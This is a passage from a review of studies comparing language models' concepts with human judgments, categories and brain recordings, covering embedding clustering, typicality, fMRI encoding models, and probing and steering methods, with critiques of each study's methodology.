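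Training on test questions mostly raises a model's scores, so failures are more informative than successes. The ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, and *ConceptARC at Scale* acknowledges that models may have trained on them. If they did, the 23% is an even worse result.

The wording of a prompt can raise or lower scores. Chlapanis and colleagues added an instruction to the association prompt asking models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the concept. Agreement with people fell for all three models tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 0.26 to 0.16. When the added instruction instead asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. Asking for twelve properties instead of four brought no model above 0.35. Differences of this size could easily change how models rank, but they are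 small compared with a gap of 0.6. Researchers can also introduce errors when they turn an experiment with buttons and sliders into a prompt. Wu and colleagues guard against this by generating the human version and the model's prompt from a single specification, which a researcher checks against the original experiment.

*The Grounding Gap* used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to code open-ended answers. In the association task, it agreed with human labels on 67% of the answers, close to the 69% on which the two human labellers agreed with each other. Replacing Gemini's labels with the human ones changed the average score by 0.014. This check covers only the models' answers. A different team had coded the German participants' answers years earlier, and if the two teams distinguished emotions from associations differently, that would lower every model's score without lowering the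 ceiling. This problem is less of a concern in the clue task, because its coder was tested on labels from the original study and agreed with them slightly more often than the original coders agreed with each other.

Finally, nearly all of these studies test chatbots, whose makers have trained them to give helpful and correct answers. That training could suppress the loose, personal associations that people produce. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two chatbots with their *base* versions, which have learned only to predict text. Base models cannot follow instructions reliably, so both versions received three worked examples to continue. The base version of Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 and the chatbot 0.36, and for Gemma 3 4B the scores were 0.41 and 0.37. Both base models also wrote more about inner states than the chatbots did. The size of the difference is uncertain because the examples influence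 what a base model writes. Chatbot training may well move models away from people, but it cannot fully explain how they differ, because 42% of the Gemma base model's answers and 49% of the Qwen base model's were verbal associations, compared with 26% of people's.

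## Studies that compare model embeddings with human categories and similarity judgments

When a model's parameters are public, researchers can measure its embeddings directly instead of asking it questions. They can then check whether the embeddings for "robin" and "sparrow" are close together, even if the model is bad at following instructions or using a seven-point scale. But the results depend on which layer the researchers use and what text surrounds each word.

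### Categories and typicality in more than 40 models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025) compared models with the results of classic experiments on categories. They digitised three datasets from the 1970s. Two came from Rosch, one with 48 items in 8 categories and the other with 552 items in 10. The third, with 449 items in 18 categories, came from Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, who studied borderline membership. Together the datasets contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, along with people's typicality ratings. The researchers tested more than 40 models, including encoders such as BERT, decoders with up to 72 billion parameters, and the older static systems word2vec and GloVe.

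The researchers took two kinds of embedding from each language model. The static embedding was the model's stored entry for the word, before any processing. For the contextual embedding, they put the word into the sentence "This is a ___." and averaged the representations of its tokens at each layer. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, keeping each item as close as possible to the centre of its cluster.

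On adjusted mutual information, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.45 with static embeddings and 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, higher than decoders a hundred times its size. Encoders still scored higher than decoders when Shani and colleagues compared only model families with similar training data, though the researchers acknowledge that this does not rule out every other difference.

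Models therefore recover broad categories well above chance, but it is hard to say how far 0.55 is below human performance. The datasets deliberately include poor examples, such as *bat* under birds and *bandaid* under clothing, so a model that groups bandaids with medical supplies gets a lower score. Nobody measured how closely people's own groupings of these items would match the datasets' categories.

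The static average of 0.45 is also doubtful, because no score is above 0.30 in the paper's table of static scores for individual models. BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three datasets, and Llama 3.1 70B between 0.00 and 0.03. The few models missing from the table cannot raise the average to 0.45, even if they did much better.

Shani and colleagues tested typicality by correlating people's ratings with the cosine between each item and its category's name, such as *robin* and *bird*. On the 552-item dataset, the correlation for static embeddings was 0.16 for Llama 3 70B, 0.28 for BERT-large and 0.35 for word2vec. At the layers that produced the best clusters, it was only 0.02 for Llama 3 70B and 0.15 for BERT-large. The researchers conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but little of their graded structure, and that the layers best at separating categories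 are worse at typicality. The second conclusion fits BERT better than decoders, because 13 of the 24 decoders with both scores on this dataset did better at the clustering layer than with static embeddings.

This test may understate what the models have learned. Rosch and Mervis found typical items near the middle of a map of the category's members, but the embedding of the category's name may lie elsewhere. People write *furniture* when discussing shops and removal vans, and seldom as a substitute for *chair*. The calculation also appears to pool all the categories, because the cutoff for statistical significance in the 552-item dataset falls between correlations of 0.082 and 0.084, as it would for a single calculation over all 552 items. With pooling, a model could order the items in each category perfectly and still get a mediocre score if *fruit* were close to every fruit and *furniture*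 were far from every piece of furniture. These flaws do not explain the whole result, though, because word2vec did clearly better than the decoders on the same test.

Shani and colleagues also traced when categories appear, using 57 versions of OLMo-7B saved throughout its training. In this one model, agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45, about 80% of its final value, in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. It then improved slowly, while the layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd. The researchers interpret this move as the model finding a more efficient encoding, but it could equally mean that the last layers were specialising in predicting the next token.

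### Whether models compress concepts better than people

The paper's most striking claim is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, and that people accept inefficiency in return for richer meaning. The idea behind it is that sorting things into categories saves effort but loses detail. Someone who remembers only that they saw "a bird" has less to remember, but can no longer say which bird. Shani and colleagues score any grouping of *N* items with

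*L* = complexity + *β* × distortion,

where a lower *L* is better and *β* sets how much lost detail matters. They set *β* to 1 for their main comparison.

Complexity is the amount of information needed to say which cluster an item belongs to:

complexity = log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n* log₂ *n*,

where *n* is the number of items in a cluster and the sum runs over all clusters. For eight items in two clusters of four, log₂ 8 is 3 and the second part is (4 × 2 + 4 × 2) / 8 = 2, so the complexity is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. One yes-or-no question is enough to identify the cluster.

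Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its cluster. It is 0 if every item has its own cluster, but complexity is then at its maximum of log₂ *N* for *N* items. If all the items are in one cluster, complexity is 0 and distortion is at its highest.

K-means clusters of the models' embeddings had a lower *L* than the human categories at every number of clusters Shani and colleagues tried. However, both parts of the score put the human categories at an unfair disadvantage.

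Complexity depends only on the sizes of the clusters. A cluster of four birds and a cluster of four chairs have a complexity of 1 bit, and so do two clusters that each contain two birds and two chairs. Complexity is lower when the sizes are uneven, so splitting the same eight items into seven and one gives only 0.54 bits. The experimenters chose the sizes of the human categories. Rosch's ten categories are all about the same size, which puts their complexity close to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten clusters. The k-means clusters can be of any size, and any unevenness lowers their complexity. This part of the comparison therefore reflects how Rosch put together her questionnaire more than how people think.

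Measuring distortion gives the models a more direct advantage. The human data consist of category lists and ratings, with no coordinates, so the distortion of the human categories has to be calculated on the model's own embeddings. K-means looks for the clusters that minimise distortion on those same embeddings. If it finds the best possible clusters, the same number of human categories can at best match their distortion.

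Suppose a model arranges four animals on a line, mostly according to whether they fly, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the mouse at 5. K-means pairs the robin with the bat and the penguin with the mouse. Each animal is 0.5 from the centre of its pair, so the distortion is 0.25 and *L* is 1.25. People pair the two birds and the two mammals, which puts each animal 2 from the centre of its pair on the model's line, so the distortion is 4 and *L* is 5. On a line that reflected human similarity, with the robin at 0, the penguin at 1, the bat at 4 and the mouse at 5, the scores would be reversed, with *L* at 1.25 for the human pairs and 5 for the model's. Comparing *L* therefore shows only that people and the model group the animals differently, which the clustering scores had already established.

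The units are also a problem, because complexity is measured in bits and distortion in squared units of the embedding space. Doubling every coordinate leaves all the relations between items unchanged but quadruples the distortion. If every embedding has length 1, the distortion of a single cluster containing everything is at most 1. An even split into two clusters adds 1 bit of complexity and reduces distortion by at most 1, so it can never score better than putting robins, chairs and trousers in the same cluster.

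Other results in the paper also suggest that a low *L* is not a sign of good concepts. Static embeddings had a lower *L* than contextual ones, although they matched human categories less well. Across 13 chatbots, *L* did not correlate significantly with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (*r* = −0.20). Shani and colleagues take this as a hint that human inefficiency serves flexible thinking, but comparing models cannot show what human categories are for. They describe their measures as one of many ways to look at the question.

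Human categories look efficient in studies that judge them by a standard independent of any language model. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) studied how languages divide up colours. Their score also penalises complexity, but it measures how much a listener learns from a word about the colour the speaker has in mind, rather than distance in a model's embedding space. By this score, colour names across languages come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the same approach to names for household containers and animals.

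Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) report in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle, while some other leading models end up with simpler systems than people use. Colour names differ from Rosch's categories, so these studies don't establish whether her categories are efficient. They do show that the answer depends on what counts as lost meaning in the score.

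### Representations drawn from definitions

A bare word, or a word in "This is a ___.", gives a model little context. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models definitions instead. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who compared ratings of the senses and movement.) Xu, Zhang and colleagues showed a model several definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word it defined, and then a new definition and an arrow. The model had to supply the word. They took its representation at the last arrow from the second-to-last layer. A definition removes the ambiguity of a word like *bat*, and even a decoder's representation at the last arrow can reflect the whole definition.

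Xu, Zhang and colleagues mainly used the base version of LLaMA3-70B. Given definitions of the objects in THINGS, it produced the right word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. They also gave it a false example that paired the definition being tested with a meaningless label. The model copied the label when this was the only example, but switched to the right word as they added correct examples of other objects.

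The arrangement of the objects also became stable. The model's similarity table after 120 examples correlated at 0.80 with its table after one example and at 0.97 with its table after 24. Suresh and colleagues had found that GPT-3's conceptual structure changed from task to task, but in a newer model doing a single task, the structure evidently persists despite large changes in the surrounding text.

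Xu, Zhang and colleagues then compared these representations with human judgments, using two older kinds of embedding, FastText and sense vectors, as baselines. FastText is static, like word2vec. Sense vectors combine word2vec with WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and have a separate point for each meaning of a word.

| Test | FastText | Sense vectors | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with similarity ratings of word pairs | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
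| Odd-one-out accuracy | 43.5% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
| Objects closest to the centre of the right category | 77.9% | 85.1% | 90.6% |

The odd-one-out result is the easiest to interpret because the human ceiling is known. The researchers estimated it at 67.7%, so LLaMA3-70B got a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling. It did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture, which is unsurprising because people saw pictures of the objects, while the model was given definitions that often don't mention colour or texture.

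The definitions also gave the model an advantage over FastText, which had only the word. WordNet defines a puffin as a seabird and a lion as a feline, so a model that reads these definitions has practically been told the category. Sense vectors are a fairer baseline because they also draw on WordNet, and LLaMA3-70B beat them by less than three points on the odd-one-out task.

The most informative test measured differences within a category. It used human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or clothing by age. For each combination, the researchers gave the model the two extremes as examples, such as an ant and a whale for size. They drew a line from the representation of one extreme to that of the other and measured how far along it each remaining item lay. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between two halves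 of the human participants. This counts against a broad reading of Shani and colleagues' finding that models miss fine distinctions. LLaMA3-70B evidently has a lot of information about how animals differ, although the cosine similarity between *robin* and *bird* might not reveal it. But the prompt specified the feature, which made the task easier, as it did when chatbots rated words on dimensions that researchers named.

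### Size and instruction tuning

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for the design choices that make a model's representations more like people's. They asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about 128 objects from THINGS. For each question, the model chose which of two objects, such as a banjo or a car, was more similar to a third, such as a lion. The researchers used the answers to build a map of the objects for each model, then compared it with a map based on 4.7 million human choices, using Procrustes analysis. They used the models' answers rather than their activations because nobody knows which part of each model to compare with people, and because this way people and models take much the same test.

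The best model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accounted for 49% of the variation in the human map, and the worst, GPT-J, for about 3%. Instruction tuning, the stage of behavioural training that teaches a model to follow instructions, was the strongest predictor of a good match. The base version of Gemma 3 27B accounted for 14% and the instruction-tuned version for 46%. Larger models matched people better (*r* = 0.45), but size had no separate effect once Studdiford and colleagues controlled for other features, such as the number of values in a model's embeddings. Larger models usually have longer embeddings, so the data cannot fully separate the effects of size and embedding length. The researchers found much the same pattern with 213 emotion words.

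A base model may do badly on this test because it doesn't reliably answer questions, even if its representations resemble people's. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) separates these two things by measuring both embeddings and answers in the same models. For each of 2,539 word triplets, at least 17 people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. A model's embeddings were scored by taking the word with the higher cosine similarity to the third word, at the layer that agreed best with the majority of people. The table shows, for some of the 32 models tested, the share of triplets on which each model agreed with that majority. Guessing would score 0.50.

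| Model | Embeddings, base version | Embeddings, instruction-tuned | Answers, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Model size strongly affected the answers but barely affected the embeddings. Llama 3.2 1B answered no better than chance, although 99% of its answers were in the right format and its embeddings agreed with the majority on 80% of triplets. The best base model, OpenELM, had only 450 million parameters. Small models contain information about similarity that they can't use to answer questions. This fits the results of Studdiford and colleagues, who found a link between size and human-likeness in models' answers.

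It also suggests that much of the benefit they found from instruction tuning is in how the models answer questions. Instruction tuning raised the embedding scores of Llama and Gemma by one to five points. The Qwen models gained 11 to 14 points, but part of that may come from the input format. The instruction-tuned models received each word inside a chat template, whereas the base models received it alone or nearly alone. Models often represent the first token of a text unusually, which may have affected the comparison.

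Linhardt and colleagues describe the embeddings of even small models as reaching human-level alignment, because the average person also agreed with the majority 82% of the time. However, a model that predicted the majority perfectly would score 100%. Many of the triplets are also easy, such as choosing whether *pear* or *merchandise* is closer to *fruit*, or whether *watermill* or *fingerlike* is closer to *waterwheel*. The embeddings were poor at distinguishing the easy triplets from the hard ones, as how clearly a model favoured one word correlated at less than 0.4 with how strongly people agreed.

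In some of the mistakes, people seem to have matched words by association and the models by type. Most people judged *meow* closer to *cat* than *rat* is, but *rat* was closer in every base model's embeddings. For *dryer*, people chose *lint*, while *dishwasher* was closer in the models' embeddings. Linhardt and colleagues draw this pattern from a handful of examples. This difference may also help explain why LLaMA3-70B did well on the word-pair ratings in the study by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, because those ratings come from SimLex-999, which was designed to measure similarity of meaning separately from association.

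A model's size may matter more for things it has seldom read about. Shani and colleagues found no relation in English between a model's size and how well its clusters matched human categories. Even a small model has probably read enough English text about everyday objects such as cats and dryers. When they translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did better, which they attribute to the smaller amount of training text in those languages. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) compared models with knowledge bases such as WikiData, which cover far more than everyday objects, and found that larger models matched them better.

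### How much of the disagreement comes from method

Some of the worst results come from static embeddings. In a modern decoder, these are only the input to dozens of layers that do most of the processing, so the near-zero scores of Llama 3.1 70B are weak evidence about the model as a whole. Many items also have no static embedding of their own. Llama's tokeniser splits the average item in these datasets into 2.2 tokens, and averaging the embeddings of the fragments of "candelabra" doesn't produce anything very meaningful. BERT needs only 1.65 tokens per item. But splitting cannot fully explain the low scores, because Gemma also needs 1.65 and its static embeddings never scored above 0.16 on the clustering test.

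The choice of layer also matters, and the best layer differs between models. Linhardt and colleagues found that agreement with people rose almost steadily through most of OpenELM-1.1B's layers but had two peaks in Gemma 2 2B. Xu, Zhang and colleagues always used the second-to-last layer, which may suit some models better than others. The other two teams that read embeddings chose the best layer using the same items they reported scores for, so their scores are somewhat too high.

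The wording of the prompt and the method of combining tokens seem to matter less, as long as the prompt adds no information about the object. Shani and colleagues tried eight sentence templates and four ways of combining tokens on eight models. They chose a neutral sentence and a plain average because these gave the most consistent results. Replacing the neutral sentence with a definition is a much bigger change, because a definition does add information about the object.

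A less obvious choice is whether to subtract the average embedding before calculating cosines. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), changes it to −1. Linhardt and colleagues subtracted the average, which slightly improved agreement with people in most models.

None of these choices fully explains the low typicality scores, because BERT and the decoders also did badly with contextual embeddings from their best clustering layers. The more favourable studies mostly tested something other than typicality, since triplets of randomly chosen objects mostly test broad categories. Even so, the results of Studdiford and colleagues show a hint of the same weakness. The models' maps were closer to the human map for objects that people consider typical of their category, and so further from it for unusual objects, where a mismatch is most likely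 to cause trouble. A fairer typicality test would give models definitions or other informative context, measure distance from the centre of each category, and calculate the correlation for each category separately.

These findings about embeddings also cover only open models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models' answers but do not publish the activations. The largest model in any of the four main studies has 72 billion parameters. Studdiford and colleagues could include GPT-5.4 because their method needs only answers, and several much smaller open models matched people better than it did. But the same method would miss similarities that Llama 3.2 1B's embeddings contain, so GPT-5.4's score may not reflect its representations either.

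## Studies that compare models with brain recordings

People's ratings, lists of associations and odd-one-out choices depend on the task as well as on their concepts. Brain recordings measure how people represent things without relying on such answers. Most come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain called *voxels*. The signal is noisy, so correlations in this field are often much lower than those between ratings.

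### How an encoding model works

An *encoding model* predicts brain activity from a language model's representations. People read some sentences in the scanner, and the researcher gives the model the same sentences and records its representation of each one. The researcher then looks for a set of weights that turns these representations into the responses of a particular voxel. If *X* is a table with one row of model activations per sentence, and *y* lists the voxel's responses to those sentences, the weights *w* are those that minimise

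‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + *α*‖*w*‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduces the risk that a map this flexible will fit noise.

Researchers typically fit the weights on 80% of the sentences, predict the responses to the held-out 20%, and score the weights by correlating the predictions with the measured responses. They repeat this until every sentence has been held out once.

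### Regions that respond to a concept in words and in pictures

A model might predict activity in a language-processing brain region well because of grammar or the form of words. Regions that respond to a concept the same way whether people read about it or see a picture of it provide better evidence about concepts. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues looked for such regions in scans that Francisco Pereira and colleagues published in 2018. During the scans, seventeen people thought about 180 concepts, including *bird*, *table* and *emotion*. They saw each concept's name in a sentence, in a cloud of related words, and next to a picture.

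For each voxel in each format, Ryskina and colleagues listed the average responses to the 180 concepts. They correlated each pair of the voxel's three lists and averaged the correlations to get its *semantic consistency*. A voxel scores high if, for example, it responds strongly to *bird* and weakly to *art* in all three formats. Consistent voxels were concentrated in three areas of the left hemisphere, one of which processes vision rather than language. Some of the consistency may come from reading the same word, because the concept's name was on the screen in every format.

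The researchers then built encoding models from 15 language models, some of which also process images. The encoding models better predicted brain areas that were more consistent. Across 360 areas, the correlation between consistency and prediction accuracy was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. It was only 0.17 for pictures, partly because the encoding models also predicted visual areas that respond to the image and not necessarily to the concept. In the consistent area that processes vision, predictions were better for more consistent voxels but were unrelated to how strongly a voxel responded to language.

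Each concept appeared in four to six different sentences. If sentences about the same concept were in both the training and test sets, any representation that identified the concept would have helped to predict consistent voxels. The word-cloud result avoids this problem because Ryskina and colleagues averaged the responses to each concept's word clouds, so no concept in the test set was also in the training set.

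They also compared models and brains with RSA, and all 15 models matched the three areas better than shuffled brain data did. Instruction tuning made no noticeable difference, and larger models did not clearly match better than smaller ones. The size result fits Linhardt and colleagues' finding that a model's size affects its answers much more than its embeddings.

### Whether learning from pictures helps

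*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection of scans to compare six vision-language models, which process images and text, with four text-only models. It uses RSA because an encoding model's score depends on the fitting as well as the representations.

When people had read sentences, no correlation between a model and the brain recordings was above 0.10. Two older vision-language models, VisualBERT and LXMERT, matched the recordings better than the text-only BERT did. The newer LLaVA-NeXT and IDEFICS2 did not do significantly better than Llama 3 and Mistral, the text-only models they are based on. When people had seen pictures, all six vision-language models did better than their text-only counterparts, and VisualBERT's correlation reached 0.48 in visual regions. But the vision-language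 models had also received the pictures, while the text-only models had received only the word.

Bavaresco and colleagues repeated the picture test without giving any model the pictures, to separate what the models had learned from what the pictures added. The scores of CLIP, ALIGN, VisualBERT and LLaVA-NeXT fell sharply, so they had depended heavily on the pictures. LXMERT and IDEFICS2 hardly changed and still beat BERT and Mistral, which suggests that they had learned something brain-like about the concepts during training. VisualBERT still beat every text-only model, while ALIGN fell below BERT.

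A second test used the sentence data. Bavaresco and colleagues removed from each vision-language model's similarity table everything that its text-only counterpart's table could predict, then correlated the remainder with the brain data. In language regions, the correlation fell significantly only for IDEFICS2. In visual regions, it fell significantly for both IDEFICS2 and LLaVA-NeXT. They conclude that the other models' match with the brain comes from multimodal training. The evidence for this is weak, because the original correlations were so low that a real drop would have been hard to detect.

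The models also differ in size, training data and design, so the study cannot show that pictures caused the advantage. Ryskina and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing vision-language models against the text-only models they were built from. When given only text, the two kinds matched the brain about equally well. Pictures therefore seem to help some models and not others, much as in the rating experiments.

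### Who did what to whom

Understanding a sentence also requires combining its concepts. "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment" use the same words to describe different events. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, tested whether brains and models distinguish such sentences to the same degree. They wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. Sentences in a set shared many words, but in some the nouns had swapped roles. Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner, and another 502 rated how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning.

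The table shows how well several methods matched recordings from the brain's language regions and people's ratings on the 918 pairs in which both sentences came from the same set. The scores for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are averages over five models. The role-based method uses GPT-4 to label who acts, what is acted on and so on, then compares static word embeddings role by role. The meaning-graph method represents each sentence as a network of linked concepts.

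| Method | Correlation with brain | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformer embeddings | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Meaning graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role-based method | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, asked for ratings | – | 0.838 |

Averaging word vectors placed sentences with swapped roles close together, but they were further apart in the brain data. Transformer embeddings fell in between. Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, most of which have different vocabulary, the transformers matched the language regions no better than the word average did, and both correlations were positive. A study using ordinary text could therefore easily miss how the models differ from the brain on sentences with swapped roles.

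The models do have information about roles. GPT-4 gave the ratings closest to people's and also supplied the labels for the role-based method. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers can represent roles but do not combine them with word meanings as the brain does. Chlapanis and colleagues similarly found that models could rate emotion well but seldom mentioned it unprompted.

However, people's own ratings of these pairs barely correlated with the brain data, although the raters agreed closely with one another. Fodor and colleagues suggest that this may be because comparing sentences side by side differs from reading them one at a time. Whatever the reason, a poor match with these scans doesn't show that a model interprets the sentences differently from people. A reviewer of *When word order matters* also objected that the sentences were not fully controlled for vocabulary.

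### What else can produce a good prediction

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, predicted all of the explainable brain activity in one dataset. They also found that models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the three datasets behind these results in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* and found serious problems.

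One problem was that test sentences could come from the same passages as training sentences. This happened in a dataset where people had read short passages a sentence at a time. Brain activity at neighbouring moments is similar for reasons unrelated to the text. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that used no language, only information about which sentences were close together in time, and it predicted brain activity at least as well as GPT-2 XL. When they held out whole passages, the baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but remained clearly positive. Models that were better at predicting the next word were no longer better at predicting brain activity, except for the difference between static embeddings and all other models.

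In the passage data, simple features (a sentence's position, its number of words and static embeddings of its words) accounted for over 85% of the variation that GPT-2 XL still predicted. Adding GPT-2 XL to these features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels.

An untrained model is a useful control for such effects. It has the same architecture and receives the same text, but its parameters are random, so it has learned nothing about concepts. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that untrained models predicted brain activity surprisingly well, and suggested that the architecture itself might be brain-like. But when whole passages were held out for testing, position and word count accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT-2 XL predicted. A trained model's score is therefore much more informative when compared with its untrained version's score. Even the difference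 between the two scores doesn't isolate concepts, since training also teaches a model grammar and which words are common.

These criticisms apply to three small datasets with five to ten participants each. Hadidi and colleagues note that studies with more data and longer stories often do find a link between next-word prediction and brain prediction. A sentence's position in a passage also cannot explain Ryskina and colleagues' results, because their participants saw the concepts in random order.

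*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used a different control, models trained on protein sequences. These models scored at most 0.03 on 243 sentences, compared with 0.23 for the weakest text model. The text models' scores also held when Parra reduced the brain data to 50 dimensions. These results make it unlikely that the match comes from the architecture or the large number of voxels. But a protein model has no vocabulary of English words, whereas even an untrained language model has a distinct, random representation for each token, which a fitted map can use. Parra also doesn't say whether the test sets kept passages whole.

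When Parra removed the signals that encode word order, scores fell by up to 0.4. This could mean that sentence structure affects how well models match brain recordings, but removing those signals also disrupts many of the models' other computations.

Other studies have tried to identify which information produces the match. Fodor and Wehbe (2026) analysed scans of three people who had listened to about twenty hours of stories. About 60% of the variation they could explain came from words and their senses, and 30% from syntax and roles. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined what GPT-2 XL failed to predict, which was mainly social and emotional content and everyday physical knowledge. Further training on texts about these subjects improved the match.

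### A small shared part of a large representation

A fitted map can also predict brain activity well while using only a small part of a model's representation. Suppose a model represents a robin as (10, 1), a penguin as (−10, 1), an aeroplane as (10, −1) and a chair as (−10, −1). The first number encodes whether the thing flies and the second whether it is an animal. If a voxel responds only to whether something is an animal, the weights (0, 1) predict its response perfectly. Yet in the model's space the robin is 2 units from the aeroplane and 20 from the penguin, and flight accounts for 99% of the variation. RSA would detect this mismatch because it compares distances without reweighting the two numbers.

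Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, measured how much of a real language model's representation an encoding model needs to predict brain activity. They used recordings of people listening to a podcast or stories, or watching a film. They fitted an ordinary encoding model, found the directions in the embedding space that contributed most to its predictions, and refitted it using only those directions. Keeping 1% to 3% of the original number of dimensions was enough for full performance. For the podcast, this was about 20 dimensions on average.

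When Paris and Finn instead kept the directions in which the embeddings varied most, they generally needed hundreds of them. The directions that predict brain activity are therefore different from those that dominate the similarities between embeddings. This may help explain why a model can predict brain activity well and still do poorly on tests that use the cosine between whole embeddings.

The useful directions learned from some participants worked well for others and, to a lesser extent, across datasets. But they also carried information about the loudness of the speech, although the models had received only transcripts. Presumably the directions captured features of the text that tend to go with loudness, so the predictions may depend on something that accompanies a concept rather than on the concept itself. A few dimensions were also enough for a GPT-2 with random parameters to reach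 its own best performance, so needing only a few dimensions is not a sign that a model has learned concepts.

Paris and Finn leave open why the shared part is so small. The recordings may be too coarse to capture more than a few dimensions of brain activity, or the models may lack some of the information in the recordings. Better recordings should reveal more shared dimensions in the first case, and mostly more activity that the models can't predict in the second.

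## Studies of features and directions inside models

An encoding model's score doesn't show whether the language model uses the information that predicts brain activity. Researchers who look for concepts inside language models have the same problem, but unlike most neuroscientists, they can change particular activations and run the model again.

### Probes, autoencoders and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. To build one for *bird*, researchers collect passages about birds and passages about other things, and record the model's activations *r* at some layer for each passage. They then fit weights *v* and a constant *b* so that *v·r* + *b* is positive for the bird passages and negative for the others, and test the probe on new passages. The weights define a direction in the model's activation space, and the probe classifies a passage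 as being about birds when its activations lie far enough along that direction.

Probes find only the concepts that researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder proposes its own. It learns a long list of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and approximates each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *f*₁ is the activity of the first feature. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total activity, so most features are at zero most of the time. People then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "birds". In October 2023, Anthropic used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool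 that produces ordinary-language explanations of activations.

Neither probes nor autoencoders show that the model uses what they find. A probe can detect birds from any representation that preserves the words of the passage, even if no later layer responds to the difference between birds and other things. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, not to find what later layers respond to.

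An *intervention* tests this directly. In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations, so that *r* becomes *r* + *αv*, and watch how the output changes. They can also remove the direction and see what the model can no longer do. If adding the bird direction makes the model write about birds, and adding a random direction of the same length doesn't, later layers must respond to the bird direction. A large addition may still have effects that never occur in the model's ordinary activity, so the most convincing studies show that evidence from the direction's natural activity agrees with evidence from the intervention.

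### Neurons that respond to a concept

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, tested how well each neuron in a model could detect particular concepts. For each concept, they gave the model 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other concepts, all written by another language model. They counted a neuron as an "expert" on *cat* if its activity alone separated the cat sentences from the rest with an average precision of at least 0.5. A neuron unrelated to cats would score about 0.29. They measured the similarity of two concepts by dividing the number of neurons that were experts on both by the number that were experts on at least one.

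The researchers compared these similarities with human ratings of 1,000 word pairs, using three models from the open Pythia family. The rank correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.79 for the largest (12 billion). People agreed with each other at 0.84. Cosines between word embeddings reached only 0.25, but those embeddings were taken from the models' last layer and for words without context, and embeddings work poorly under both conditions.

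The score of 0.79 may be high partly because the sentences used for different concepts overlap in content. As Fedzechkina and colleagues point out, a sentence about cats may also mention dogs. A neuron that responds to talk of pets would then be an expert on both, even if the model doesn't represent cats and dogs as similar. Comparing the vocabulary of the two sets of sentences would show how much of the score could come from this overlap.

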